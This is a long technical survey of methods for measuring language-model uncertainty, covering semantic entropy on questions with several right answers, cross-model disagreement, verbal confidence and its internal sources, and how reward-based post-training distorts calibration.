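To test semantic entropy on questions with several right answers, Tomov and colleagues needed a reference distribution p* for each question. They adapted two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, into MAQA* and AmbigQA*. A language model first rewrote the questions to ask for a single answer, so that "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

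Tomov and colleagues then divided English Wikipedia into 65 million short passages and searched for those that contained both a keyword from the question and one of the right answers. A passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without stating that he founded the company, so they used another model to check whether each passage stated the relevant fact. Each answer's share of the matching passages became its probability in p*. For "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", 188 passages supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They dropped questions if any of the right answers had no matching passage, which left 468 questions in MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*.

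They estimated the answer distribution p from 30 samples per question and used the divergence KL(p*‖p) as the measure of the model's true ignorance. The table shows how often each signal ranked two questions in the same order as the divergence did, where chance would give 0.5. Each range covers base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Signal | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
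|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information of a three-model ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every signal does much worse when several answers are right, as we would expect for semantic entropy from the proof about p. The ensemble's score falls most, from about 0.86 on TriviaQA to chance on MAQA*. The probes do slightly better than semantic entropy on MAQA*, but not by enough to be useful. Scores on AmbigQA* are higher partly because, for many of its questions, p* puts nearly all the probability on one answer, so they resemble ordinary trivia.

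Iterative prompting did not do better, although its inventors designed it for questions with several answers. It gives the model a possible answer to the question, then measures how much the model's own answer changes. A model that knows the subject should change its answer little. Like the hints that Ahdritz and colleagues insert before a prompt, the method depends on how readily a model repeats what it has just read. Tomov and colleagues consider its assumptions about model behaviour unrealistic.

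Larger models did not solve the problem. As the Gemma 3 base models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often knows none of the correct answers and produces arbitrary ones, so the spread of its answers does indicate ignorance, whereas a larger model spreads its probability over correct answers.

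The scores also fell steadily as the entropy of p* increased. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores dropped below 0.5, so an operator who knew that every question was this ambiguous would do better to reverse the signal.

The Wikipedia counts are the weakest part of this experiment, because a model can give a right answer every time and still diverge from them. The divergence is about 0.9 nats for a model that always names Elsa. That figure depends on the probability given to right answers that never appeared in the samples, which Tomov and colleagues arbitrarily set to 0.01. With 0.001, the divergence would be about 1.6 nats.

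Tomov and colleagues repeated the counts on two other large collections of text and got similar distributions. The counts therefore seem stable, but this doesn't show that a knowledgeable model ought to match them. That claim gets somewhat better support from another result, that models diverged less from p* on questions whose facts appeared more often. When the researchers allowed for error in the counts, semantic entropy's score for Gemma 3-12B on MAQA* fell from 0.55 to as low as 0.50, so noise in p* doesn't seem to have made the signals look worse than they are.

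Evidence from both Wikipedia and the matched questions of Goloburda and colleagues suggests that semantic entropy loses much of its value when a question has several right answers, even if the exact scores depend on the counts.

### Varying the reading of the question

Some questions have several right answers only because they are vague. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, deal with these by varying the question instead of the model. A language model writes several clarifications, such as "'This country' refers to the US" for the question "Who is the president of this country?" The program adds each clarification to the question in turn, samples answers and averages the resulting answer distributions. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

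total entropy = mutual information between clarification and answer + average entropy after clarification.

The first part measures how much the answer depends on the reading of the question, and Hou and colleagues use it to estimate the uncertainty due to ambiguity. The second part is the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear. The same formula is used for ensembles of models, but there the two parts are interpreted the other way round. Disagreement between ensemble members counts as epistemic uncertainty, whereas disagreement between readings counts as aleatoric.

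Suppose "Who won the championship in 2024?" could equally refer to football or basketball. If the model always names the same team when the question specifies football, and always names the same other team when it specifies basketball, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it due to ambiguity. If it splits its answers evenly between two teams in each sport, the total is 1.39 nats, half from the ambiguity and half from uncertainty about the winner. Asking the user which sport they mean would remove only the first half.

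Hou and colleagues tested whether the first part could identify ambiguous questions in a sample of 200 from AmbigQA, with answers from GPT-3.5. The first part ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 72% of the time when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, and 90% of the time with clarifications that people had written for the dataset. Semantic entropy did so 55% of the time, as did asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous.

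Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the possible readings. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA are subtle, and some become apparent only after reading several Wikipedia pages. If a model hasn't learned that a film has a remake, its clarifications won't distinguish the two versions. The uncertainty about the director may then look like ignorance, or may not appear at all if the model has learned about only one of the films. The method can therefore separate ambiguity from ignorance only as far as the model that writes the clarifications has learned about the subject. Hou and colleagues had ChatGPT write a set of instructions with obvious ambiguities, on which their method scored 81% with a model's clarifications and 97% with the correct ones.

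Clarification can't help when a clear question has several right answers. Someone who asks for one part of the fire triangle has no particular part in mind, so there is nothing to clarify. The model's 1.1 nats of entropy all stay in the second part of the formula, where they look like ignorance. A program could add "name the part that is a gas", which would reduce the entropy to zero but change the question. Rewording can't settle the outcome of a coin toss either. Hou and colleagues accept that the second part estimates epistemic uncertainty only if all aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, and they concentrate on the first part.

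### Using other models to catch consistent mistakes

Clarifying a question or taking more samples won't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Such mistakes are common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems, with 50 answers per question in each run. In one comparison on the science questions, the samples agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

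A different model may not make the same mistake. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measure the average difference in meaning between one model's answers and those of several others, then subtract the average difference among the first model's own answers. They call the result epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model always answers that Vänern is in Norway, while the other models give Norway half the time and Sweden half the time. If the difference is 0 for two answers with the same meaning and 1 otherwise, the model's answers differ from each other by 0 on average and from the other models' answers by 0.5, so its epistemic uncertainty is 0.5.

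The subtraction is a sensible attempt to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If every model gives "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" a third of the time each, any two answers differ two-thirds of the time, whether they come from one model or two, so the score is 0. But the score is also 0 if all the models sample in the same proportions from three answers of which only one is right. If one model always gives "heat" and the others always give "oxygen", the score is 1 although both answers are right. The mutual information of an ensemble has the same weakness.

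Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared ten samples from one model with ten from five models, two from each. Adding the disagreement between models raised the average score for ranking right and wrong answers on every task, by up to 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers on which a model's own samples agreed most, the wrong ones differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did. Measuring disagreement between models worked best where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly, and poorly on summarising news, where many summaries are acceptable.

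In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give a second model the question and the first model's answer, and compute the perplexity the second model assigns to the answer's tokens. If one model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, another may give "1942" a low probability. On the exam questions of MMLU, this score averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. On trivia, the first model's own probabilities sometimes predicted correctness better. The check needs only one pass through the second model, so it uses 10 to 100 times less compute than methods that generate more text, but those methods rank answers better. It also has the usual problem with questions that have several right answers, since a second model that knows all three parts of the fire triangle will give "heat" only a third of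 its probability.

These checks fail when both models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If models erred at random, two of them would choose the same wrong option a third of the time when both were wrong. Models agreed substantially more often than that, and two closely related models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, regardless of developer. Ding also found that different companies' models shared consistent errors more often than their individual error rates would explain.

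Choosing a model from another family helps less than one might hope. Let two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that both accept it as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Using one kind of probe on 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept 4.2% at the first correlation and 3.3% at the second, compared with 1% if their errors are independent. The actual share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. A more accurate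 second model would therefore help more than one that is only different.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. Those six shared errors can be detected without knowing any arithmetic. In the other four pairs, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones. The method therefore detects few shared errors in models that rarely contradict themselves, however often they are wrong.

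### Do these methods only find clusters?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. Unsupervised clustering programs sort data into groups without being told what the groups should be. They can measure how tightly the data fit together, but not whether the groups mean anything. Semantic entropy is explicitly a clustering method, because it groups answers and measures how they are distributed among the groups. Other methods link similar answers in a network and estimate how many separate groups it contains. With all these methods, ten answers with the same meaning form one tight group and get the same score whether they are true or false.

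Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True). They plot a model's internal states while it judges its own answers and find that the states for high and low P(True) form separate clusters. This part is less convincing, because any program that sorts answers into two kinds is likely to have different internal states for them, whether or not it sorts them correctly.

Chen and colleagues also show that the methods differ in which questions they rate most uncertain. For each method, they took the 10% of questions rated most uncertain in QASC, a set of school science questions, with answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then compared each pair of methods using Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both selections divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.08 for semantic entropy and P(True), 0.13 for semantic entropy and a network method, and 0.22 for the network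 method and P(True). With 1,000 questions, each selection would contain 100, and the pairs would share about 15, 24 and 37 questions respectively, compared with about 10 for two random selections.

An operator who flags the most doubtful tenth of answers for review would therefore send reviewers mostly different answers depending on the method. The result comes from one model and one dataset, and some of the disagreement may be arbitrary. For example, if a model gives the same answer every time to most questions, many of them will tie with an entropy of zero. The low overlap also seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' claim that the methods are "philosophically identical", since methods that measure the same thing should select more of the same questions.

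The main reply to the criticism is that a measure of consistency can still be evidence of truth. Tomov and colleagues prove theorems connecting consistency to truth when each question has one right answer and the model's average loss is low. Chen and colleagues are right that the samples alone can't establish either condition. But Farquhar and colleagues never claimed to detect consistent errors, and an average score of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and datasets is hard to attribute to tuning.

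Chen and colleagues answer that such averages mostly reflect easy cases, in which a model is visibly unsure and wrong. They propose a much harder test, which allows false alarms on very few correct answers, such as 0.1%, and measures how many mistakes a method still catches. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a method that ranks 79% of pairs correctly would catch only about 3% of mistakes at that rate, and about 44% if false alarms were allowed on 10% of correct answers. Semantic entropy may therefore be good enough for deciding which answers a person should check first, but still miss most mistakes when an operator can tolerate few false alarms.

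They also suggest reporting a method's performance across a range of temperatures instead of only at the best one. They exempt ensembles of separately trained models and predictors trained on graded answers from their criticism, since neither relies on agreement among one model's answers.

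## Asking the model how confident it is

Besides sampling a model's answers, we can ask it how confident it is, and its reply can convey more than a single probability. A forecaster could describe the untested lopsided coin as "about even, but I have little to go on" and the fair coin as "about even, and another toss won't change my mind", even though the answer distribution p is half heads and half tails for both. The proof by Tomov and colleagues that p doesn't determine ignorance doesn't rule out expressing ignorance this way, because a statement of confidence answers a different prompt and has its own sampling distribution. Experiments are needed to test whether such statements reflect the model's ignorance.

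A model's stated confidence in an answer could be a report of p, the probability that it samples that answer. It could also be a fresh estimate of whether the answer is right, or an imitation of how people hedge. Suppose a model names heat, fuel and oxygen a third of the time each when asked for one part of the fire triangle, and has just answered "heat". It would state 33% if it were reporting p, but close to 100% if it were estimating whether "heat" is right. If it were imitating people, it would sound sure on subjects where writers usually sound sure, regardless of what it had learned about them.

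### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and its confidence as a percentage in the same reply. The operator can also get the answer first, then show it to the model and ask for the percentage. This resembles P(True), except that the operator reads the number the model writes instead of the probability of the token "True". A third method is to ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, which makes the model consider alternatives. A fourth is to have the model reason at length before it answers.

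Operators can also offer the model a scale of phrases. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten, from "No chance" (0–10%) through "Better than even" (50–60%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). None of these formats lets the model report that it has little information to base its estimate on. That would require a second statement, such as giving both a lower and an upper probability.

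### Early results and recent ones

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin et al., 2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic problems. The model stayed moderately calibrated on kinds of problem that the training hadn't covered. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) instead prompted chat models for a probability. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

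In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results. In one comparison, stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and methods with access to the model's internals reached only about 61%. They also found that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and then, when asked again, give a different answer with 95% confidence. As with the forecasts for the box of lopsided coins, stated confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for ranking answers.

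According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% in five commercial models (*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, 2025).

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, and its average confidence was 67%. The corresponding figures were 63% and 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 23% and 88% for DeepSeek V4. For five of the six models, confidence was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong matches. Lee chose the texts to mislead, since the teenager's is the most formal,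 and three texts can't show how common the problem is. But the results do show that an average confidence close to the average accuracy, like GPT-5.6 Sol's, is weak evidence about any particular answer.

### Where the number comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of stated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it a trivia question with its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose a confidence phrase without reasoning. They focused on the line break right after the answer. The request for a rating came later in the prompt, so it couldn't affect the model's internal state at that point.

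The researchers copied this state from a question where the model reported low confidence into one where it reported high confidence. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. When they stopped the model from attending to the question and answer while producing its rating, the rating hardly changed. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate an answer as soon as the answer is complete, and to retrieve that evaluation when asked.

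Stated confidence reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of its variation, while the model's internal state after the answer explained 38%. This is evidence against the idea that the model reports p, but it isn't conclusive because the six measures cover only one wording of the answer. The results fit better with the model making a fresh estimate of whether it is right. However, stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

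A model may also hold information that its stated number leaves out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes found a well-calibrated signal in the activations of a model forecasting events, while the probabilities it wrote were overconfident. The paper calls this a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. That may overstate what the model knows, since a probe trained on known outcomes can get some of its calibration from them. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites supporting evidence from Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction in a model's activations that tracks calibration is at right angles to the one that tracks stated confidence, so one can change without the other.

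Imitation of human hedging probably plays a part too. Ulmer and colleagues found that how commercial models hedge depends heavily on the subject and the conversation. The same is true of people, who often hedge for reasons unrelated to probability, such as politeness to a superior.

### Can a model describe its own answer distribution?

In *SelfReflect* (2025; ICLR 2026), Kirchhof and colleagues tested directly whether models can report p. They wanted a model to summarize every answer it considers possible and how likely each one is. If it answers "Sweden" six times in ten, "Norway" three times and "Finland" once, a good summary would be "probably Sweden, possibly Norway, with a small chance of Finland".

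Their score measures how much information about the answers the summary preserves. A separate language model predicts words in the answers, once after reading the summary and once after reading a set of sampled answers. The score is the distance between the two sets of predictions, so lower is better. If the summary is as informative as the samples, the predictions should match. "Sweden" on its own would score worse than the full summary, because it wouldn't lead a reader to expect "Norway" three times in ten.

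The score ranked good summaries above ones with altered facts in 99% of cases, and above accurate ones that left out some possibilities or details in 93%. It ranked summaries with percentages above plain lists of the same options in 80%. The researchers also asked people which of two summaries better matched ten sampled answers. Agreement between the score and the majority of raters was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, and agreement between individual raters was 0.72.

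They then tested 20 open models on 3,000 factual questions. The baseline was the model's most likely answer with no mention of uncertainty, which is the best possible summary when the model always gives the same answer. The table shows some of the scores, in thousandths.

| Model | Plain answer | Reasoning, then a summary | Summary of 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 89 |
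| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 97 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | 91 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning model) | 103 | 104 | 90 |

On their own, the models generally did no better than the plain answer, and often did worse. Asking for all the options without reasoning didn't help either, apart from differences of a point or two in a few models. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 good summaries. It improved on the training questions but not on new ones, so it had apparently memorised summaries without learning to access its own distribution.

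The models succeeded when the program sampled ten answers and put them back into the prompt. Twenty samples were only slightly better. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries scored 88, while people summarising the same kind of samples scored 90. The models can therefore describe a distribution when given samples from it, but they lack access to it otherwise.

When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned first, it listed several options for 75% of questions, though its samples varied on only 46%. The paper calls the listing and the variation nearly independent, which is a little too strong, since the model listed several options for 85% of the questions on which its samples varied and 67% of the rest. Still, a user who saw a list of alternatives would learn little about whether the model's samples varied. The lists were useful in another way, because they included the right answer somewhat more often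 than the plain answer was right (74% of the time against 71%).

Even a perfect summary of p would have the same limits as p. "Heat, fuel or oxygen" doesn't show whether the model treats all three answers as correct or is uncertain which one is. A reader who knows some chemistry can tell from the list, which makes it more useful than an entropy of 1.1 nats, but a reader who needed to ask the question may not be able to.

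### More reasoning, better confidence

If models can summarise their answers only after seeing them, a long chain of reasoning might help by writing alternatives down. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this in *Read Your Own Mind* with DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model. They set the number of reasoning tokens for each question. If the model finished early, the program added "Wait," to make it continue. When the tokens ran out, the model had to give its answer and its confidence as a percentage.

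One experiment used 270 questions, mostly trivia, school arithmetic and a few competition mathematics problems. Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 56% of the time. This rose to 80% with 500 tokens of reasoning and 85% with about 3,400. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones. The model was therefore still badly overconfident when wrong, but its percentages had become useful for comparing answers.

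They computed semantic entropy from ten short answers without reasoning, which used roughly 220 tokens in total. The table compares this with stated confidence, both without reasoning and with about the same number of tokens.

| Questions | Measure | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, about 220 tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Ranking | 66% | 84% | 89% |
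| Facts | Accuracy of answers | 51% | 53% | 47% |
| Mathematics | Ranking | 59% | 73% | 86% |
| Mathematics | Accuracy of answers | 27% | 56% | 25% |

The mathematics results are hard to interpret. Reasoning changed the answers as well as the confidence, so the methods were tested on different sets of mistakes. The questions also ranged from school arithmetic to competition problems, so any signal that tracked difficulty would rank them fairly well. The factual questions are better evidence, because reasoning hardly changed how many the model got right but made its confidence much more informative.

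### Introspection or more sampling?

Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek's stated percentage summarises the alternatives that come up while it reasons, and that the model has no hidden sense of confidence. To test this, they gave only DeepSeek's reasoning text to GPT-4o-mini and had it predict DeepSeek's answer. The entropy of those predictions ranked DeepSeek's right and wrong answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 85% for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. Since GPT-4o-mini had only the text to work from, this leaves little for introspection to explain.

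But the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The outsider's entropy and DeepSeek's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.57, so they often disagreed about particular answers even though they did equally well overall. DeepSeek's confidence was better than chance on factual questions even without reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's stated confidence by changing an internal state, with no reasoning text to summarise. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found its calibrated signal at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and reports that the forecast was largely fixed by then.

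The most plausible reading is that models have a rough internal evaluation, which they report imperfectly, and that reasoning adds evidence anyone could use. On this reading, most of DeepSeek's improvement comes from something close to sampling, though the answers considered in one line of thought aren't independent and can include some the model would almost never give. This would explain why reasoning improved DeepSeek's ranking of its answers, which requires predicting mistakes, but did not help the models in *SelfReflect* describe their answer distributions, which requires reporting p.

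Asking a model to state its confidence saves an operator less compute than it seems to. A bare percentage takes few tokens but is often a poor estimate, and one that follows several hundred tokens of reasoning takes about as much compute as ten short samples.

### What "likely" means

When a model expresses its confidence in words, a reader has to interpret them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert 11 probability phrases into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the other phrases somewhat higher numbers than people did.

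The largest gap between models and people was for "possible", which models put at about 51 on average and people at 37. Neither average is much use, because people split into two groups, one that takes "possible" to mean close to zero and one that takes it to mean about fifty. Models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96, closer to 100 than people's, which added up to 85. Petridis and colleagues also had models convert a number into a phrase and back. Most models were reasonably consistent, but a few did no better than chance.

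The meaning of an uncertainty phrase also depends on context. Ulmer and colleagues recount that people take "possible" to mean a higher probability when a doctor uses it about deafness than about insomnia, even if both are equally common. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models showed a different bias, giving the same phrase a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they believed.

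A model that defines "likely" as 75% may be right 95% or 40% of the time when it uses the word. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether the hedges models use predict if their answers are correct. They collected the numerical values people assign to 115 phrases, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 hedge their answers, and scored each hedge by its human-assigned value. The scores predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o's hedges beat semantic entropy by 5.6 percentage points on a set of science questions but did worse than chance on school mathematics.

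Duan and colleagues therefore learn a separate confidence value for each phrase from graded answers. If a model wrote "likely" on 200 answers and 180 were right, "likely" should count as about 90% for that model. This method did better than others that use a single answer and about as well as methods that use several. But the values also depend on the questions. A phrase that means 90% on school arithmetic could mean 30% on competition problems, so a company would need to fit the values on questions like its own.

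### Telling ignorance from difficulty and plurality

Nearly all these tests measure whether a model's stated confidence predicts its mistakes, which is a weaker claim than that it tracks the model's ignorance. To show the stronger claim, an experimenter has to change what the model knows while holding other things fixed, and then change those other things while holding its knowledge fixed.

The number of right answers is the easiest thing to vary. For *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. For example, a question might ask for one person who received a certain award within a range of years. Widening the range adds right answers without changing the kind of knowledge required. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent.

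| Right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Percentage stated with the answer | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Several candidates with percentages | 81.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Percentage stated in a later reply | 63.6 | 60.9 | 56.1 | 54.4 |
| P(True), after seeing other candidates | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 87.8 |

An accurate estimate of the chance of being right should rise by about 14 points from left to right, but every kind of stated confidence falls. The candidate list falls most, as expected if the candidates have to share 100%. The nine-point fall in the later reply is more revealing, because there the model is asked only about the answer it already gave. Stated confidence therefore behaves partly like a report of p, whatever the model is asked for. The percentage stated with the answer looks stable mainly because it is always near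 the top of the scale.

Asking about each answer separately means the answers no longer have to share a total probability of 1, but it creates another ambiguity. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) measured an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's P(True) for its answer and for rival answers, and added them up. The total often exceeded 1, especially when the model's answer was wrong, apparently because a model that lacks knowledge accepts any suggested answer. A high total could therefore be a sign of ignorance, but it could also mean that the question has several correct answers. If the question asks for one element of the fire triangle, the total should be about 3, because heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct.

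Difficulty needs a different control. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small models scored students' work and stated their confidence. All three reported lower confidence where human scorers disagreed, and Claude Haiku's average fell from 91% to 83%. This is sensible, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge. Where competent people disagree about a score, at least some of the uncertainty may come from the work itself, and a model could learn which work is hard to score without learning anything about its own abilities.

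A better test would use two models with different training data, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK). Each model should state higher confidence on questions that only it can answer than on questions that only the other can. The two models couldn't both show this pattern if their confidence reflected only how hard a question is for models in general. An experimenter could also teach a model some invented facts and withhold others of the same kind, then check that its confidence differs between the two groups and doesn't change with the number of right answers a question has.

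Even a model that passed these tests would correctly give 50% for both coins. To check whether "I have little to go on" reflects how little the model knows about a coin, the experimenter can tell it that a practice toss landed heads and ask again. Only its forecast of heads for the lopsided coin should rise. If the forecasts move by the same amount whichever coin the model described as uncertain, the phrase does not reflect what the model knows.

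## How post-training changes the three signals

In post-training, developers adjust a model so that its outputs score well with human raters, automatic checks or another model. This changes the model's sampling distribution, so token probabilities, variation among samples and stated confidence can all shift even if the model has learned nothing new about the world.

### What a reward does to a probability

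In a common form of post-training, each output y earns a reward r(y), and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its earlier distribution, p_old. The training looks for the distribution q that maximises

average reward under q − β × KL(q‖p_old),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(q‖p_new). Since Z doesn't depend on q, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, and that happens only when q equals p_new.

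Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and β is 0.5. A's weight becomes 0.6 × e², or 4.43, while B's stays at 0.4. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.29 nats, and the chance that ten samples all agree rises from less than 1% to 42%.

If raters preferred A only because it sounded more familiar, their preference was not evidence that A was true. Suppose the model was calibrated before post-training and gave A a probability of 60%, so 60% of such answers were correct. After post-training, it gives such answers a probability of 92%, but still only 60% of them are correct.

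Rewarding only correct answers doesn't prevent this. Suppose the model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right on 60% of them and B on 40%. The average rewards are then 0.6 and 0.4, and with β at 0.1 the formula again gives probabilities of 0.92 for A and 0.08 for B. Training raises the accuracy of sampled answers from 52% to 58%, as intended, but how often the model samples each answer no longer matches how often that answer is right.

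When a question has several right answers, the effect of post-training depends on which ones the answer key accepts. Suppose a model asked for one part of the fire triangle gives heat, fuel and oxygen 30% each and smoke 10%. If all three right answers earn a reward of 1 and β is 0.5, they rise to about 33% each and smoke falls to 1.5%. The formula multiplies equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so it preserves the spread among right answers while reducing the spread due to error. If the key lists only heat, heat rises to 76%, and fuel and oxygen fall to 10% each.

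The new spread therefore combines what the model had learned with what the training rewarded. For any two answers, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is its value before post-training plus the difference in reward divided by β. Users rarely know the rewards or β, so they usually can't subtract the reward term. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably reverse the change either, because the right temperature depends on the original split. A temperature of 5.9 would restore the 60/40 split in the first example, but an original split of 90/10 with the same rewards would need 1.9.

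Real training only approximates this optimum, because developers stop early and the model uses the same parameters for every question. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

### Calibration before and after

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the best-known record of such a change in a leading model, showed that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated and that post-training with human feedback made them less so. Later reports have mostly dropped the comparison. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports for nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of them reported calibration, though all gave results on dozens of benchmarks. Most of what outsiders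 know about the effect therefore comes from smaller open models.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measuring calibration by meaning instead of by token. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They treated the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group was right. They ran more than 650 experiments with models of up to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics.

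Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were not, and they were usually overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to pretraining, which minimises cross-entropy on real text. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to one of two answers on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696 nats, and lowering the 70% to 60% would cut it to 0.673. Pretraining should find an improvement this simple. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

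Like the reward formula, the adjustments in their proof multiply the probability of every wording of an answer by an exponential factor. Pretraining uses such a factor only where it makes the model's probabilities fit the text better, while reward training uses it wherever it earns more reward. In the example above, moving from 60% to 92% raises the loss from 0.67 to 1.05 nats, which pretraining would have penalised.

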